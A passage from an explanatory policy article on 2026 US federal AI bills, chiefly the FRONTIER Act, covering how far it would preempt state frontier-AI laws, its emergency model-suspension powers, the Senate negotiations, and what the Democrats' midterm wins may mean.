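This proposal is stricter than the state laws in several ways. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas the states let each company choose its own. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's parameters even if nobody was hurt. The spending test would cover a laboratory with modest sales and a huge research budget, although one with no sales would stay in the lowest tier.

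The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The developer could ask for a hearing and later go to court. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on that ground. Unless the government gave a different reason for acting, developers would face a published procedure instead of improvised measures like the export controls used against Anthropic in June.

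The bill's preemption clause is much narrower than the June draft's. It covers disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own agencies and enforce general laws. A bias test for the hiring tool has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so a state could require one before the first sale. The clause should also leave Colorado's notices and California's new chatbot law in place.

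But the clause protects developers of every size, including those with no federal duties. If the start-up described earlier used fewer than 10^26 operations to train a cheap model as good at hacking as the best of 2026, the bill would require nothing of it, and California could not make it publish a risk assessment or hire an auditor. The state frontier laws don't cover that start-up either, but a legislature could amend them, and the FRONTIER Act would block the most obvious amendments.

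Federal officials could not fill the gap by regulation either. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would keep ordinary models from crossing the thresholds over time, but it would not bring in smaller models that gain dangerous abilities. An emergency order would cover later models trained largely on a suspended model's outputs, but it would bind only the original developer and people connected to it or acting with it, so an unconnected start-up that had distilled the model could continue.

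The wording leaves some doubt about how far the clause reaches. It stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations". A court might read "new" as exempting existing laws, but the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at statutes such as those of California, New York and Illinois. The part on incident reporting is looser than the rest, covering "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without always requiring a link to catastrophe. A developer might therefore use it to resist a state rule on reporting chatbots that encourage adults to harm themselves. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has also criticised the drafting.

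The clause may be too narrow for its purpose, because a plain ban on releasing a dangerous model, like the one New York's legislature passed in June 2025, is not obviously a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. A state might therefore be able to forbid a release but not require the documents that would show whether the ban was justified. Developers would argue that such a ban conflicted with the federal scheme, and a court could well agree.

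### The Senate talks

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating a tougher bill, but they had published no text by the middle of the month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a release, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but without a text, nobody outside the talks can tell whether it would override only three state frontier laws or also every state rule on hiring tools.

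The table compares the proposals, and its last column shows whether under each one a state could make the hiring firm test its tool for bias before selling it.

| Proposal | Duties at the frontier | What states could not do | State laws on use | Bias test before sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Regulate AI, for ten and later five years | Mostly suspended | Blocked |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Frameworks, incident reports, audits twice a year | Regulate the development of any model, for three years | Survive | Probably blocked |
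| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Three tiers of duties, emergency suspensions | Add rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports, with no end date | Survive | Allowed |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Duty of care, power to block releases | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unknown |

Other members want narrower laws. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for a testing programme in the Energy Department, and one by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to require a "kill switch" in powerful models. Senator John Kennedy wanted a kill switch that companies would control. Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) reports that he thought a broader AI bill was impossible before the midterm elections and probably impossible in the weeks after.

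### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that because AI products cross state borders, a person in a state with no frontier law deserves the same protection as a Californian. "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines", Obernolte and Trahan wrote when they released the June draft, adding that protections "that depend on your zip code are not enough". Another argument for preemption is democratic, since SB 53 in effect covers every major developer in the world but only Californians elect the legislators who wrote it.

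The second argument is about cost. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters contrasted the act with a "fifty-state patchwork". His co-sponsor Scott Franklin said the act would let smaller innovators build new technologies instead of dealing with "unnecessary federal red tape".

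The three state laws on frontier AI are nearly alike, so there isn't much of a patchwork so far. A company that meets New York's deadline for incident reports also meets California's, and the companies affected can easily pay a lawyer to track the differences. They might have a stronger complaint if other states passed quite different laws, and Michigan's pending bill suggests that could happen.

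State laws differ more on ordinary AI. A small firm selling hiring software has to comply with Colorado's notice requirements, New York City's audit requirements and California's rules on automated decisions. The FRONTIER Act would leave all of these in place, so it would do little for the firms that find fifty sets of rules hardest to afford. The moratorium would have helped them much more, but only by suspending the protections in those rules. A federal law on hiring tools could give small firms one standard without suspending protections, though neither House bill contains such a standard.

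### The case for state experiment

Critics of preemption think Congress is too slow to be the only regulator. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, said the June draft would turn "the current floor" on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". He called state legislators a "backstop" who had acted on technology while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes both men.

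The federal bills are good evidence for this view. California wrote the basic duties, Illinois added a yearly outside audit, and Obernolte and Trahan borrowed from both. Without the states, Congress would have had far less to copy. Virginia has also ordered a study of licensed auditors. But these experiments have so far produced only drafting ideas, so Congress would be settling on a design before learning whether it works.

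Timing is a more immediate problem. ARI objects that the FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws at once, while the market for private verifiers will take years to build. The bill also gives developers at least a year to publish their frameworks. If it became law in March 2027, California's duty to publish a framework could end that month, and the federal duty would not begin until March 2028 at the earliest. The Institute for Security and Technology warned of the same gap in its comments on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying each part of the preemption until the matching federal duty took effect, which would place no new burden on developers.

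Both House bills keep a role for the states by letting their attorneys general request companies' reports and sue to enforce the federal rules. This guards against a federal government that neglects enforcement, but not against federal rules that are too weak or cover too few models.

Federal law can also set a minimum and let states go further. House plans from November 2026 would not override stricter state laws. Developers would still face different rules in different states, but a state could regulate a dangerous small model without waiting for Congress. People who want oversight of every deployment would lose nothing, but those who want freedom below the threshold would have to persuade each state as well as Congress.

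### After the midterms

None of these bills came close to passing before the elections. As of 17 September, none of the eleven bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, had pushed for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could "self-police". Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and said the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies.

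In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they take control in January 2027. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Bills that have not passed by January will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to introduce it again. The Democrats will be able to hold hearings and bring bills to a vote, but Trump can veto any bill that passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

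The obvious trade is for Democrats to accept preemption, which Trump asked for in his order of December 2025, in return for strict rules at the frontier. Democrats disagree about what they should get in return. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats are doing on AI. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, which suggests that she might accept it alongside a strong one. A narrow clause like the FRONTIER Act's would be more acceptable to Democrats who care most about hiring tools and chatbots than to those who worry about cheap, dangerous models.

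If the two sides cannot agree, the states will keep making the rules. Three more state laws, in New York, Illinois and Colorado, are due to take effect in January.
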